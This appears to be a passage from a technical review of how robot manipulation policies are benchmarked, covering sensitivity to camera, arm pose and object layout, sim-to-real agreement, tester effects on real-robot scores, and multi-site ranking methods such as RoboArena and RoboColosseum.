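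Successes also cluster where objects stand about half a meter from the robot's base. Yang and colleagues suggest that the arm reaches this distance most easily. The clustering could also arise because objects in DROID's demonstrations are mostly at that distance, which would be a loose form of layout memorization. Testing a scripted controller that knows the objects' true positions could distinguish these explanations, since the arm's limited reach would affect it but DROID's demonstrations would not.

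### Why the order differs from LIBERO-Plus

On LIBERO-Plus, moving the third-person camera reduced performance the most on average, closely followed by changing the arm's starting pose. In RoboLab, π0.5 performs as well with the third-person camera moved as with a new background. The two benchmarks don't move the camera by matched amounts, and each omits an important factor: LIBERO-Plus doesn't move the wrist camera, and RoboLab doesn't vary the arm's starting pose.

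Two other simulated tests of DROID-trained policies help fill the gap. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) applied 15 kinds of change to ten tasks and ranked the changes by how much they altered the policies' progress. Unseen target objects ranked first, moved objects second, a new third-person viewpoint eighth and new lighting fourteenth. The ranking counts improvements as well as losses, and a new viewpoint sometimes improved the results, so its eighth place may overstate the harm it does. In *MolmoSpaces*, π0.5 did worse as the arm's starting angles moved away from DROID's default, while changes in lighting had little effect.

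Training data can explain much of this pattern. DROID includes unusually varied third-person viewpoints and lighting, but it has a default arm pose, and its standard hardware includes a wrist camera that moves with the gripper. LIBERO's demonstrations vary almost none of these. Policies seem to tolerate the kinds of changes in their training data. Fei and colleagues found the same when they trained on new camera angles but not on new starting poses. No one has tested this explanation directly by retraining the DROID policies with a varied wrist camera or arm pose.

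The comparison with LIBERO only partly holds for instruction wording. Vague instructions reduced π0.5's success on RoboLab-120 from 28.0% to 15.3%. RoboLab scenes are new to the policy, so it can't infer a familiar task from the scene when the instruction is unclear.

### Six changes on real robots

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) report real-robot results in *ROBOSNAP* that are much closer to those of LIBERO-Plus. RoboSnap turns one photograph into a simulated scene that can supply extra training data. They trained π0.5 further on ten tasks in four real set-ups, using either 30 real demonstrations per task or a mixture of real and simulated ones. They then changed one condition at a time, with 30 trials per task and 300 per condition. The table shows average success in percent.

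| Change | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 5.7 | 23.3 |
| Camera at another viewpoint | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| Object moved about 10 cm | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Tablecloth added | 25.7 | 35.0 |
| Room light off | 26.3 | 37.3 |
| Extra objects on the table | 29.0 | 39.0 |

With real demonstrations only, the new arm pose removed 83% of the successes, the new viewpoint 59% and the ten-centimeter shift 49%. The other three changes removed between 11% and 21%.

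This is the same model that easily handled ten-centimeter shifts in RoboLab. The robots and tasks differ, but so does the last stage of training, which here used only thirty demonstrations of one task in one set-up. Ide and colleagues had already found that further training on single tasks makes π0.5 worse at following moved targets. Evidently, broad earlier training doesn't guarantee that a policy stays robust after a developer adapts it to a particular workplace.

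Zhang and colleagues report that the simulated data reduced the average loss from 13 to 8 percentage points. As a share of the policy's original successes, the loss fell from 41% to 20%, which is a larger improvement. But the simulated demonstrations included the same six kinds of change as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would handle changes that nobody anticipated. Each test also used only one alternative, such as one new arm pose, and a smaller change might have altered the ranking of the factors.

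### Choosing which real conditions to test

Testing every combination of conditions on a real robot takes too long for most laboratories. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) choose the conditions adaptively. They run 30 random trials, then fit a statistical model that predicts the policy's score from the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint, with an estimate of uncertainty. They use the model to pick the condition whose result should be most informative, run that trial, and repeat the cycle up to 100 trials. The best version used four small neural networks and favored conditions where their predictions differed.

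To check the method, they trained π0 on three tasks with a UR5e arm and ran 2,331 real trials, between 723 and 804 per task, covering every reachable position on an 11-by-11 grid, three table heights and three viewpoints. They then simulated adaptive and random testing by drawing results from these trials.

Adaptive testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. At about a minute per trial, that saves 20 to 40 minutes per task, a modest gain over random testing, which the paper describes as a strong baseline. Using a model saves more, because 100 trials gave a usable map of more than 700 conditions. The method assumes that the policy behaves consistently, so that a single trial represents each condition.

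Object position affected the score most, camera viewpoint slightly less and table height least. Liao and colleagues point out that the changes differed greatly in size, at about 15 centimeters for the object, 75 for the camera and 2.5 for the table. Training had covered two diagonally opposite quarters of the table, and the other two quarters were new.

In their test of setting a cup upright, a trial earned 1 point out of 3 if the gripper came within five centimeters of the cup, and more for further progress. The average was 0.28 in one of the new quarters, with the lowest table and the new viewpoint. The gripper therefore never came that close in at least 72% of those trials, so the policy usually failed before it could grasp the cup. Recording where the gripper went instead would show whether it returned to the trained quarters, as it would if the policy had memorized the layout.

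Liao and colleagues also found that the losses from two changes roughly add up. This agrees in direction with LIBERO-Plus. If losses add, the success rate with both changes is s₁₀ + s₀₁ − s₀₀, and the numerator of Fei and colleagues' interaction measure becomes

s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁ = −(s₀₀ − s₁₀)(s₀₀ − s₀₁)

which is negative whenever both changes do harm. Multiplying separate success rates would again be too optimistic.

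### Does simulated sensitivity match real sensitivity?

Yang and colleagues support RoboLab by comparing its ranking of policies with that of RoboArena, which is based on real-robot trials at many sites. The order is the same, but the rankings share only four policies, and a random order of four would match one time in 24. Agreement on overall rank also doesn't establish that the same changes cause the same failures in both.

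There is similar evidence that results from other simulators track real results. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated reconstruction ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general manipulation, but the match was weaker for precision tasks. To measure sensitivity in simulation, a given change must do similar harm in simulation and in reality.

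Sedlacek and colleagues tested this with nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Progress in simulation correlated strongly with progress in the real world for each kind of change separately. All the pairs came from one laboratory scene and its simulated counterpart.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real trials of five policies. For each policy, it rescales the harm from each kind of change so that the least damaging kind scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1, then averages the scores over policies.

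| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, contrast and light | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Object layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Unseen objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Not tested |

REALM ranks the changes by harm in the same order as the real trials. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt every policy most, but unseen objects do more harm in reality, so a developer who relied on VLA-Arena might collect the wrong data. Scaling each policy's success rates from 0 to 1 hides absolute losses, since a policy whose rates range over five percentage points gets the same 0 and 1 as one whose rates range over fifty. Each combination of policy, task and change also had only five real trials.

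The policies' sensitivities in REALM matched their real-world sensitivities best after the policies were trained in the simulator on ten demonstrations per task. With 20 demonstrations, the match was worse than with none, which the paper attributes to overfitting on single tasks. The sensitivities measured in a simulator therefore depend partly on how much the policy was trained there.

The evidence is thinnest for camera position and the arm's starting pose, the factors that hurt performance most elsewhere. The comparison of three simulators leaves out both. *PolaRiS* (2025) points out that SimplerEnv and similar tools don't support policies that use a wrist camera, so they can't test that camera's effect. Success in Zhang and colleagues' simulated scenes correlates with real success at 0.89 across the ten tasks, but that comparison covers only the original conditions. Running the same six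 changes in those scenes would show whether a simulator can predict the collapse in success that followed a new arm pose on the real robot.

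## RoboChallenge and the effect of testers on real-robot scores

Simulators reset the objects automatically before every episode, but on a real robot a person usually does it, and the score can depend heavily on where that person puts them. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeating a test with the same policy, task and objects could change the success rate from 0% to 100%, or the reverse. Chance probably doesn't explain swings that large if each test has ten attempts, as the benchmark's tests do, because a policy that truly succeeds half the time would get ten successes or ten failures in only about one test in 500.

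RoboChallenge opened in October 2025 with ten robots that researchers can control over the internet. The robots are of four types, the single-armed UR5, Franka and ARX-5 and the two-armed Aloha. The policy runs on the entrant's own computer, which requests camera images and sends motions to a queue on the robot. The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks at a fixed table, such as stacking bowls, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable.

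### Three kinds of tester

Yakefu and colleagues chose two tasks and had three groups of people test the policies:

- Experienced testers had recorded the demonstrations, and they tried to place the objects in the same range of positions.
- Uninformed testers had just read the instructions and were handling the objects for the first time.
- Adaptive testers had developed the policies and tried to get the highest score they could.

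Success rates differed considerably between groups, even after many runs. Adaptive testers recorded better results than the others. Uninformed testers got the least stable results because they didn't know how far the objects were supposed to move and tended to favor certain placements. Experienced testers came closest to a fair test but still found it hard to reproduce a range of positions by hand. The comparison covered only two tasks, so it shows that testers can change a score but not how large the change usually is.

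The adaptive testers benefited from what Yakefu and colleagues call the "sweet-spot effect". A policy often succeeds more reliably when an object is in certain positions and orientations. An adaptive tester notices which placements work and uses them more often in later attempts, while the placements still look random. Yakefu and colleagues plotted one tester's placements of a box and found that the tester had located a sweet spot and kept returning to it.

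Where a tester places the object can change the score substantially. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in a quarter of the permitted area and 30% of the time elsewhere. Its average over the whole area is 45%. A tester who puts the object in the good quarter eight times out of ten would record 78% on average. A tester who doesn't know where the policy works best could get the same result by accident, or a much lower one by favoring the rest of the area.

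Sweet spots could reflect either layout memorization or the arm's reach, as could the distances at which policies succeeded in RoboLab. Plotting the demonstrators' placements on the same map would help separate the two explanations.

### Matching a photograph

RoboChallenge responded by no longer letting testers choose where to place the objects. Its staff hold some demonstrations back from the training data and use the first image of each as a reference. Before an attempt, the tester sees one of these images laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Every policy therefore starts from nearly the same layouts, and the tester doesn't need to know the task well. Yakefu and colleagues say that this gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers, but they offer this as an observation and don't say how large the improvement was.

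The procedure prevents testers from seeking out layouts where a policy does well, but it keeps the layouts familiar to the policy. RoboChallenge supplies up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, expects entrants to fine-tune their policies on them, and takes the reference images from the same recordings. The images line up with the test scene only because the demonstrations show the same kind of table from the same camera position. Table30 therefore tests policies at stations and within a range of layouts that they have trained on. How much this rewards memorization depends on how widely the demonstrators spread the objects.

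Because the reference layouts are fixed, entrants could also tune their policies to them. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they haven't seen it happen. They publish videos of the tests, so later entrants can see the layouts.

RoboChallenge leaves lighting and slow camera drift uncontrolled, arguing that VLAs should tolerate such changes. As evidence, it altered and partly covered the images from one typical moment, and the policies' planned motions stayed much the same. Like LIBERO-PRO's appearance test, this test can't distinguish a policy that finds the target from one that replays a memorized motion, because the target stayed in the same place.

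Yakefu and colleagues also propose a protocol for comparing policies, though they had not yet used it. After the tester arranges the scene, the system picks one of several policies at random without telling the tester which. A tester could still inflate all the scores by choosing easy layouts, but could not deliberately save those layouts for a favored policy, so the ranking would still be fair.

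### Repeatability and breadth

A reset procedure can make a score repeatable, so that another test gives nearly the same result, but the test may still not cover the conditions in which people want to use the policy.

Suppose a cup may stand anywhere in a 30-centimeter square, and a policy always picks it up if it is within five centimeters of the center and never if it is farther away. A tester who places the cup by matching a photograph of it at the center will record ten successes in ten trials, and will get the same result next month. If the photograph showed the cup ten centimeters from the center, the tester would record ten failures just as reliably. Averaged over the whole square, the policy succeeds about 9% of the time. Ten random placements would give a less repeatable score, often 0%, 10% or 20%, but any of these is much closer to 9% than 100% is.

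Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive how the uncertainty depends on the number of layouts. If a robot attempts each task J times in each of K randomly drawn layouts, then

variance of the average score = (σ² + B/J) / K

where σ² measures how much the true success rate differs between layouts, and B measures how much the outcome varies between attempts in the same layout. Repeating a layout reduces only the second term. In the cup example B is zero, so repeats add nothing. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen spot leave a standard error of 28 percentage points, while one attempt at each of a hundred spots leaves 2.8.

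Gläßer and colleagues' benchmark uses an IKEA shelf with twelve compartments. A random seed determines which compartments stay empty and which get doors or drawers, and the software turns the layout into assembly instructions that any laboratory can follow. Organizers can draw the seeds at test time, so nobody can prepare for a particular layout. Gläßer and colleagues tested a Boston Dynamics Spot in one laboratory and a Hello Robot Stretch 3 in another, making 568 attempts in total to open doors and drawers.

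Spot opened 88% of the drawers over all its layouts, and Stretch opened 64%. But in small groups of layouts, Spot's rate ranged from 65% to 100% and Stretch's from 51% to 71%, so an unlucky choice of layouts would have put Stretch ahead. Both robots ran software with separate parts for perception and movement, so the differences between groups show how much layouts vary in difficulty and don't suggest memorized demonstrations.

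Testing both robots on the same seeds makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult layout lowers both scores and the effect cancels. The derivation assumes that a layout is equally difficult for both, which would be false if the policies had memorized different places, since one could do well where the other fails. Sharing layouts would then remove less of the uncertainty, and the winner could depend on which layouts the organizers chose.

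The experiment also did not test how accurately different teams would rebuild a layout from its seed, because the same researcher built the shared layouts in both laboratories.

### Low variation at low scores

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability directly. The real-robot part of their benchmark has 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot, and testers restore each layout with an image overlay like RoboChallenge's. They ran three policies through the whole test three times. Each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across the three rounds.

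This is good evidence that the procedure works, but low scores make it look better than it is. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts, and the other two in 7.2% and 4.4%. A policy that always fails a task gets the same score on that task every time. If a policy succeeded half the time on every task, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.7 points in its overall success rate, however carefully testers placed the objects.

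Scores on single tasks also varied much more than the total. The largest standard deviation for one task was 15.3 points, which success rates of 10%, 30% and 40% in the three rounds would produce. A developer who wants to know whether a robot can do one particular job therefore cannot rely much on the 1.3-point figure.

RoboDojo publishes its main test layouts but also runs each submitted policy on hidden ones. The hidden layouts don't count toward the score and are used only to check that the policy performs similarly on them. Unlike RoboChallenge's fixed references, this check guards against tuning to the published layouts.

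### Testing new layouts on purpose

*UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) separates familiar layouts from new ones. The policies it tests see only through wrist cameras and learn from demonstrations that people record with a handheld gripper. Testers place objects on a transparent board marked in five-centimeter squares, following a reference image and a written record of each position. Each of the ten tasks has 50 attempts, divided among familiar and new objects in familiar and new layouts. The table shows the average progress score out of 100 for the policies π0, π0.5 and DreamZero.

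| | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 59.6 | 45.3 |
| New objects | 53.5 | 40.2 |

Changing the layout lowered scores by 14 points, compared with six for changing the objects, so a test that used only familiar layouts would not have revealed the larger weakness. The gap was wider in a task that involved pouring beans into a basket, where π0.5 scored 74.4 with new objects in familiar positions but only 35.0 with familiar objects in new positions.

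The "new layout" column covers more than position, since in one task it means a faster turntable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policies rely on motions from the demonstrations, but the new layouts were outside the training data, so the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

*ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a remembered position nearly useless by spreading objects around a half-circle too wide for the robot to see at once, so the robot has to turn its head and torso to find them. The benchmark runs mainly in simulation, where each policy faces the same 50 random scenes per task and setting. A version of Li and colleagues' policy that couldn't turn the robot's head and torso succeeded in 0.3% of episodes, compared with 63.0% for the full version, so guessing an object's position almost never worked. The full version fell to 47.6% with new backgrounds, new lighting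 and denser clutter. Li and colleagues also tested four policies on eight real-robot tasks, with 20 attempts each, and their own policy again did best.

In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), operators randomized the object positions by hand before each of about 2,500 attempts on low-cost arms but did not record them. The paper acknowledges that this prevents any analysis of where policies succeed. Nor can anyone check whether operators gave one policy easier placements than another. Recording a photograph and coordinates, as UMI-Bench does, would make both analyses possible.

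### Scores on Table30

For the first Table30 results, from October 2025, some entrants trained a separate model for each task on all its demonstrations, while others trained one "generalist" model per type of robot on about 50 demonstrations of each task. The progress score gives credit for completed stages and subtracts some for retries.

| Policy | Training | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
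| π0.5 | Separate model per task | 42.7% | 61.8 |
| π0 | Separate model per task | 28.3% | 46.4 |
| π0.5 | Generalist | 17.7% | 31.3 |
| CogACT | Separate model per task | 11.7% | 21.8 |
| π0 | Generalist | 9.0% | 20.2 |

All five entries had fine-tuned on RoboChallenge's demonstrations, which made the layouts familiar, but Table30 was still not easy. The task-specific π0.5 succeeded in every attempt at three tasks, including stacking bowls, and failed every attempt at seven others. Unfamiliar layouts probably did not cause those failures. Some tasks require abilities that the policies lack. The average success rate was 5% on three tasks in which the camera can show the same picture at different stages, because the policies respond only to the current image and can't tell which stage they have reached.

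*RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026) reports that the robots had completed 41,969 attempts by May 2026. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a third-party list of scores, shows a newer policy called DM0 at 37.3% in February 2026. It lists π0.5 at 17.7% and π0 at 9%, which are their generalist scores, so DM0 probably also competed as a generalist. If so, its success rate was more than double that of the generalist π0.5 but did not exceed that of the task-specific π0.5.

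DM0's lead over π0.5 did not carry over to RoboDojo's real robots, where π0.5 succeeded in 12.8% of attempts and DM0 in none. The tasks and training data differed, and Chen and colleagues report that DM0 often produced unstable motions on their robots. This instability may have more to do with how DM0 was adapted to those robots than with layouts. Still, the two stations ranked the policies in opposite orders, even though both were standardized and used controlled resets.

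## RoboArena and RoboColosseum, evaluation across many sites

The real-robot benchmarks described so far mostly test policies at a few prepared stations. Alternatively, many laboratories can test the same policies in their own rooms with their own objects. Few of those layouts are likely to match the training data, so a policy gains little from memorizing where objects were. But scores from different rooms are hard to compare.

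*RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark first presented in 2021, had this problem with only two laboratories. The team tested five learning methods on four tasks: pouring, scooping, unzipping a lunchbox and fitting a block into a children's toy. Both laboratories used the same model of arm, but with different cameras and mountings, and their results on the same pouring experiment differed by 20%. The team therefore had each laboratory rank the methods on its own robot, then combined the rankings with the Plackett-Luce statistical model.

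The two laboratories' rankings agreed more closely than their scores. One simple method, which takes one image at the start and carries out the whole motion without using another, came first or tied for first on all four tasks in both laboratories. On the zipping task, though, one laboratory found clear differences among the top four methods and the other found none.

RB2 also guards against layout memorization by testing only on object positions that were not used in training. In one pouring experiment, a reinforcement learning method poured at a similar location every time, which might have scored well if the cup had never moved.

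RB2 was laborious to extend because each method had to relearn every task in each laboratory from local demonstrations. Policies that work in new rooms without retraining do not need this step.

### Two unnamed policies in one scene

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set up a network of evaluators at seven universities, all using the standard DROID robot. Each comparison has four steps:

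1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and supplies only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene with whatever objects are at hand and writes an instruction, such as "Put the tape in the drawer".
3. The evaluator runs one policy until it finishes or runs out of time, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other.
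4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

The scene has to stay the same only within a comparison, so evaluators don't need to reproduce a reference layout from another laboratory. An evaluator who favors easy placements, as some of RoboChallenge's testers did, makes the task easier for both policies. However, the evaluator resets the scene after watching the first attempt, which could make the second slightly easier or harder. Over many comparisons, the random choice of policies should even this out.

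Evaluators' preferences contain information that progress scores miss. The two disagreed in 11% of comparisons, usually or always because the policies' scores were tied or the less preferred policy scored higher. In one case both policies completed the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try, because the other dropped the object too early and had to pick it up again.

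Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons among seven policies trained on DROID. After each comparison, the evaluators also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 episodes.

### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

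Two policies of equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning. An ability gap of 1 gives the better policy a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the abilities that make the recorded preferences most likely. The model can rank policies that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other policies connects them.

Bradley-Terry treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions. But a task that defeats both policies reveals little about which is better, and a policy that is good at folding cloth may be bad at opening drawers. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden task categories, and write

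P(A preferred to B) = Σₜ νₜ · q_At · (1 − q_Bt)

where q_At = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ)) is the probability that policy A solves a task in category t. The difficulty of the category is τₜ, and ψ_At measures how much better or worse A does there than its general ability suggests. The share of comparisons in the category is νₜ. Each term in the sum is therefore the probability that the task belongs to category t, A solves it and B does not.

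The fitting procedure infers the categories without labels, alternating between estimating which category each comparison belongs to and adjusting the abilities and difficulties. With seven policies and the default 60 categories, the model has about 550 parameters, including 420 values of ψ, fitted to 612 comparisons. Even with penalties that keep the abilities and ψ values small, the individual categories probably mean little, so the correction is better judged by whether it improves the ranking.

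### The same ranking with different success rates

The Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on differences between abilities, so adding the same amount to every θ does not change them. A ranking can therefore be correct without showing whether the best policy works.

Suppose policy A has ability 1, policy B has ability 0, and neither has a special strength or weakness. The table applies the success formula above to tasks of difficulty −3, 0 and 4.

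| Tasks | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.2% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |
| Medium | 73.1% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 50.0% |
| Hard | 4.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

If evaluators prefer a policy only when it alone succeeds, A wins 73% of the decided comparisons in every row, and the easy and hard tasks produce the same number of ties. A would therefore receive the same preferences whether it almost always succeeded or almost always failed.

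Progress scores remove this ambiguity, since two failures and two successes get different scores. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of result.

### How well RoboArena's ranking holds up

To test their rankings, Atreya and colleagues used the average progress scores from all 4,284 episodes as a reference. They also compared this reference with a conventional evaluation that used 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. The table shows each method's correlation with the reference and its average rank violation, which measures the size of the performance gap between policies ranked in the wrong order.

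| Method | Correlation | Rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional evaluation | 0.69 | 13% |
| Elo, which updates ratings after each comparison | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| With the correction for task difficulty | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| Average progress in the paired episodes | 0.98 | 1.1% |

Correcting for task difficulty improved only slightly on plain Bradley-Terry. Averaging the progress scores did at least as well, though it had an advantage because the reference is also an average of progress scores.

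The correlations make the difference between RoboArena and the conventional evaluation look clearer than it is. RoboArena's rankings and the reference come from the same tasks and scenes, and 1,224 of the reference's 4,284 scores come from the comparisons being tested. The conventional evaluation used other tasks, so only its results had to carry over to unfamiliar scenes. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover just seven policies. By a standard approximation, 0.69 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95.

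About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match, so the number of trials is not the main explanation. A fairer test would build the ranking at some universities and check it at the others.

RoboArena had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 episodes by July 17, 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). In June, Creative Collaboration's *Spirit AI beats Nvidia on RoboArena robotics benchmark* (2026) reported that Spirit v1.6, from a Chinese startup, led with a score of 1,924, ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy at 1,881 and DreamZero at 1,763. If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, the 43-point lead means evaluators would prefer Spirit to Cosmos3 in about 56% of comparisons.

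That lead was uncertain. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that the leaderboard marked Spirit as having few samples and that the order of the top models was still changing. In a discussion of benchmark hacking, the post also reports that some teams had volunteered to evaluate policies but often left assigned evaluations unfinished.

Missing evaluations bias the comparison if whether they are missing depends on the result. If two policies are equally good but one team abandons half of the comparisons its policy is losing, that policy will appear to win 67% of the time, a lead of 120 Elo points. Hiding the policies' names offers limited protection because RoboArena assumes that entrants host their own policies, so a team could notice when its server was in use. The post does not say that any team did this.

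### RoboColosseum at 124 sites

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, rely on up to 30 full-time operators instead of volunteers. Between September 17 and October 28, 2026, the operators tested policies in places such as offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They used four types of robot:

- **SO-101:** a low-cost single arm.
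- **Franka:** a research arm in the DROID configuration.
- **Bimanual-YAM:** a pair of arms.
- **Unitree G1:** a walking humanoid.

RoboColosseum has two tracks. The Open Track resembles RoboArena and includes 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, each on a different task that the site proposed. Policies get no training on these tasks. In the Fine-tune Track, policies train on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 fixed tasks before the test.

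The Open Track compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Its published ratings cover every robot except the humanoid. To calculate them, Nguyen and colleagues assume that

P(policy p succeeds at task t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₚ − βₜ))

where βₜ is the task's difficulty. An operator's difficulty rating from 1 to 10 provides a starting estimate, which the results can then revise. Unlike a model of preferences alone, this one takes account of whether both policies succeeded or both failed. That would distinguish the easy and hard tasks in the worked example.

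The published ratings still need success rates beside them. A 100-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 1.78, which could mean a rise from 50% to 64% or from 2% to 3.5%.

The results are much closer to the second case. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking and handling cloth, and no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category. MolmoAct2 had the best comparison score of the five VLAs in all six. Its expected score against a system of average ability was 58% to 77%, counting a tie as half a win, but it succeeded in only 6% to 13% of attempts.

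The success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether these averages include successful attempts.

The AI agents did about as well as the VLAs, even though they had no demonstrations or training for the robots. Each agent looked at the camera images, chose a target position for the robot's joints and then looked again, with at most 30 decisions per attempt. In 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265. Opus 5.5 and Astra led their VLA opponents by an average of 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of progress, while Grok trailed by 7.5. Whatever the VLAs remembered from robot demonstrations gave them no clear advantage over the agents in these scenes.

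Nguyen and colleagues also ran a version of the held-out test that RoboArena lacks. They repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. About 85% of pairs of systems had the same order in both halves for the Franka and the two-armed robot. Only 59% did for the SO-101, when chance would give 50%, so more sites do not guarantee a reliable ranking.

Operators could reach about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, instead of about 1,000 with uniform sampling, if they favored pairs of systems whose order was most uncertain. The final ranking comes from the same data set, so this agreement does not show that the ranking would hold at new sites.

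### Training on 100 local demonstrations

For the Fine-tune Track, the five VLAs were trained on the same demonstrations and attempted each task 25 times. The table shows average success over each robot's five tasks, with average progress in parentheses, both in percent.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6 (85.4) | 84.0 (91.2) | 93.6 (97.2) | 0 (16.3) |
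| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4 (89.0) | 42.4 (56.4) | 20.0 (52.6) | 0 (22.7) |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2 (71.8) | 54.4 (78.2) | 49.6 (72.1) | 0 (19.8) |
| G0.5 | 40.0 (58.8) | 16.0 (44.8) | 75.2 (89.1) | 0 (13.3) |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8 (55.2) | 40.8 (59.4) | 30.4 (48.3) | 0 (23.2) |

No policy completed any task on the humanoid, so the policies differed only in their progress scores. They succeeded far more often on the other robots than in the Open Track, but the tasks were different.

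The order of the policies changes greatly from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measure the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every robot produces the same ranking and 0 if the policies' average ranks are all equal. For m robots and n policies,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each policy's total rank and the average total. Ranking the policies by progress gives totals of 8, 11, 11, 14 and 16, so S is 38 and W is 0.24. Four completely random rankings would produce an average W of 1/m, or 0.25. The measured agreement is therefore no better than chance.

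The humanoid accounts for much of this disagreement. Without it, W rises to 0.51, although three random rankings of five policies could easily agree that well. The training procedure may also have contributed. GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101 and fourth on both the Franka and the two-armed robot. Nguyen and colleagues kept its vision-language model fixed during training on the SO-101 but trained the whole network on the other robots. Each robot also had its own tasks, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of the robot.

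The rankings also differ between the two tracks. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track but first in the Fine-tune Track, while G0.5 fell from second place to fifth. On the two-armed robot, π0.5 rose from fourth to first. The correlations between the two tracks' rankings were −0.20 for the SO-101, −0.40 for the Franka and 0.20 for the two-armed robot.

With five policies, only a perfect match or a complete reversal would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The SO-101's correlation is especially weak evidence because its Open Track ranking was not consistent between halves of the sites. The reversals show that the Open Track order was not a reliable way to choose a policy for these fine-tuning tasks, but they do not show that the two kinds of ability are unrelated.

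### What the change in ranking implies about memorization

π0.5 may have risen to first place by memorizing the local layouts. The design of the Fine-tune Track would allow this. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot and in the same environment, and the task descriptions fix parts of the scene. In one task, two bowls start on the left and right of the table, and in another, the pen holder stands 20 centimeters from the marker. Object positions may vary within these descriptions, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report by how much.

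In this respect, the Fine-tune Track is closer to LIBERO than to the Open Track. Memorization is a serious possibility because π0.5, after similar local training, lost about half its successes when Zhang and colleagues moved an object.

But the change in ranking is not evidence of memorization. Local demonstrations also teach useful skills, such as how hard to pull a particular drawer or how to hold a particular towel, and a policy that learns these skills quickly would rise in the ranking too.

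The Fine-tune Track starts from each developer's general base model, while the Open Track uses versions already trained on a large dataset for each robot, so the two tracks also do not test the same policy before and after training. The tasks and ranking methods differ too, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against attributing the disagreement only to generalization and adaptation.

Results on single tasks are similarly ambiguous. LingBot-VLA v2 opened the Franka's drawer in all 25 attempts but made no scored progress at putting a marker in a holder. If the drawer stayed in one place while the marker moved, repeating a memorized motion would explain both results, but so would difficulty grasping thin objects. MolmoAct2, trained on the same demonstrations, had 88% success on the marker task and none on the drawer, so the choice of model matters as well as the data.

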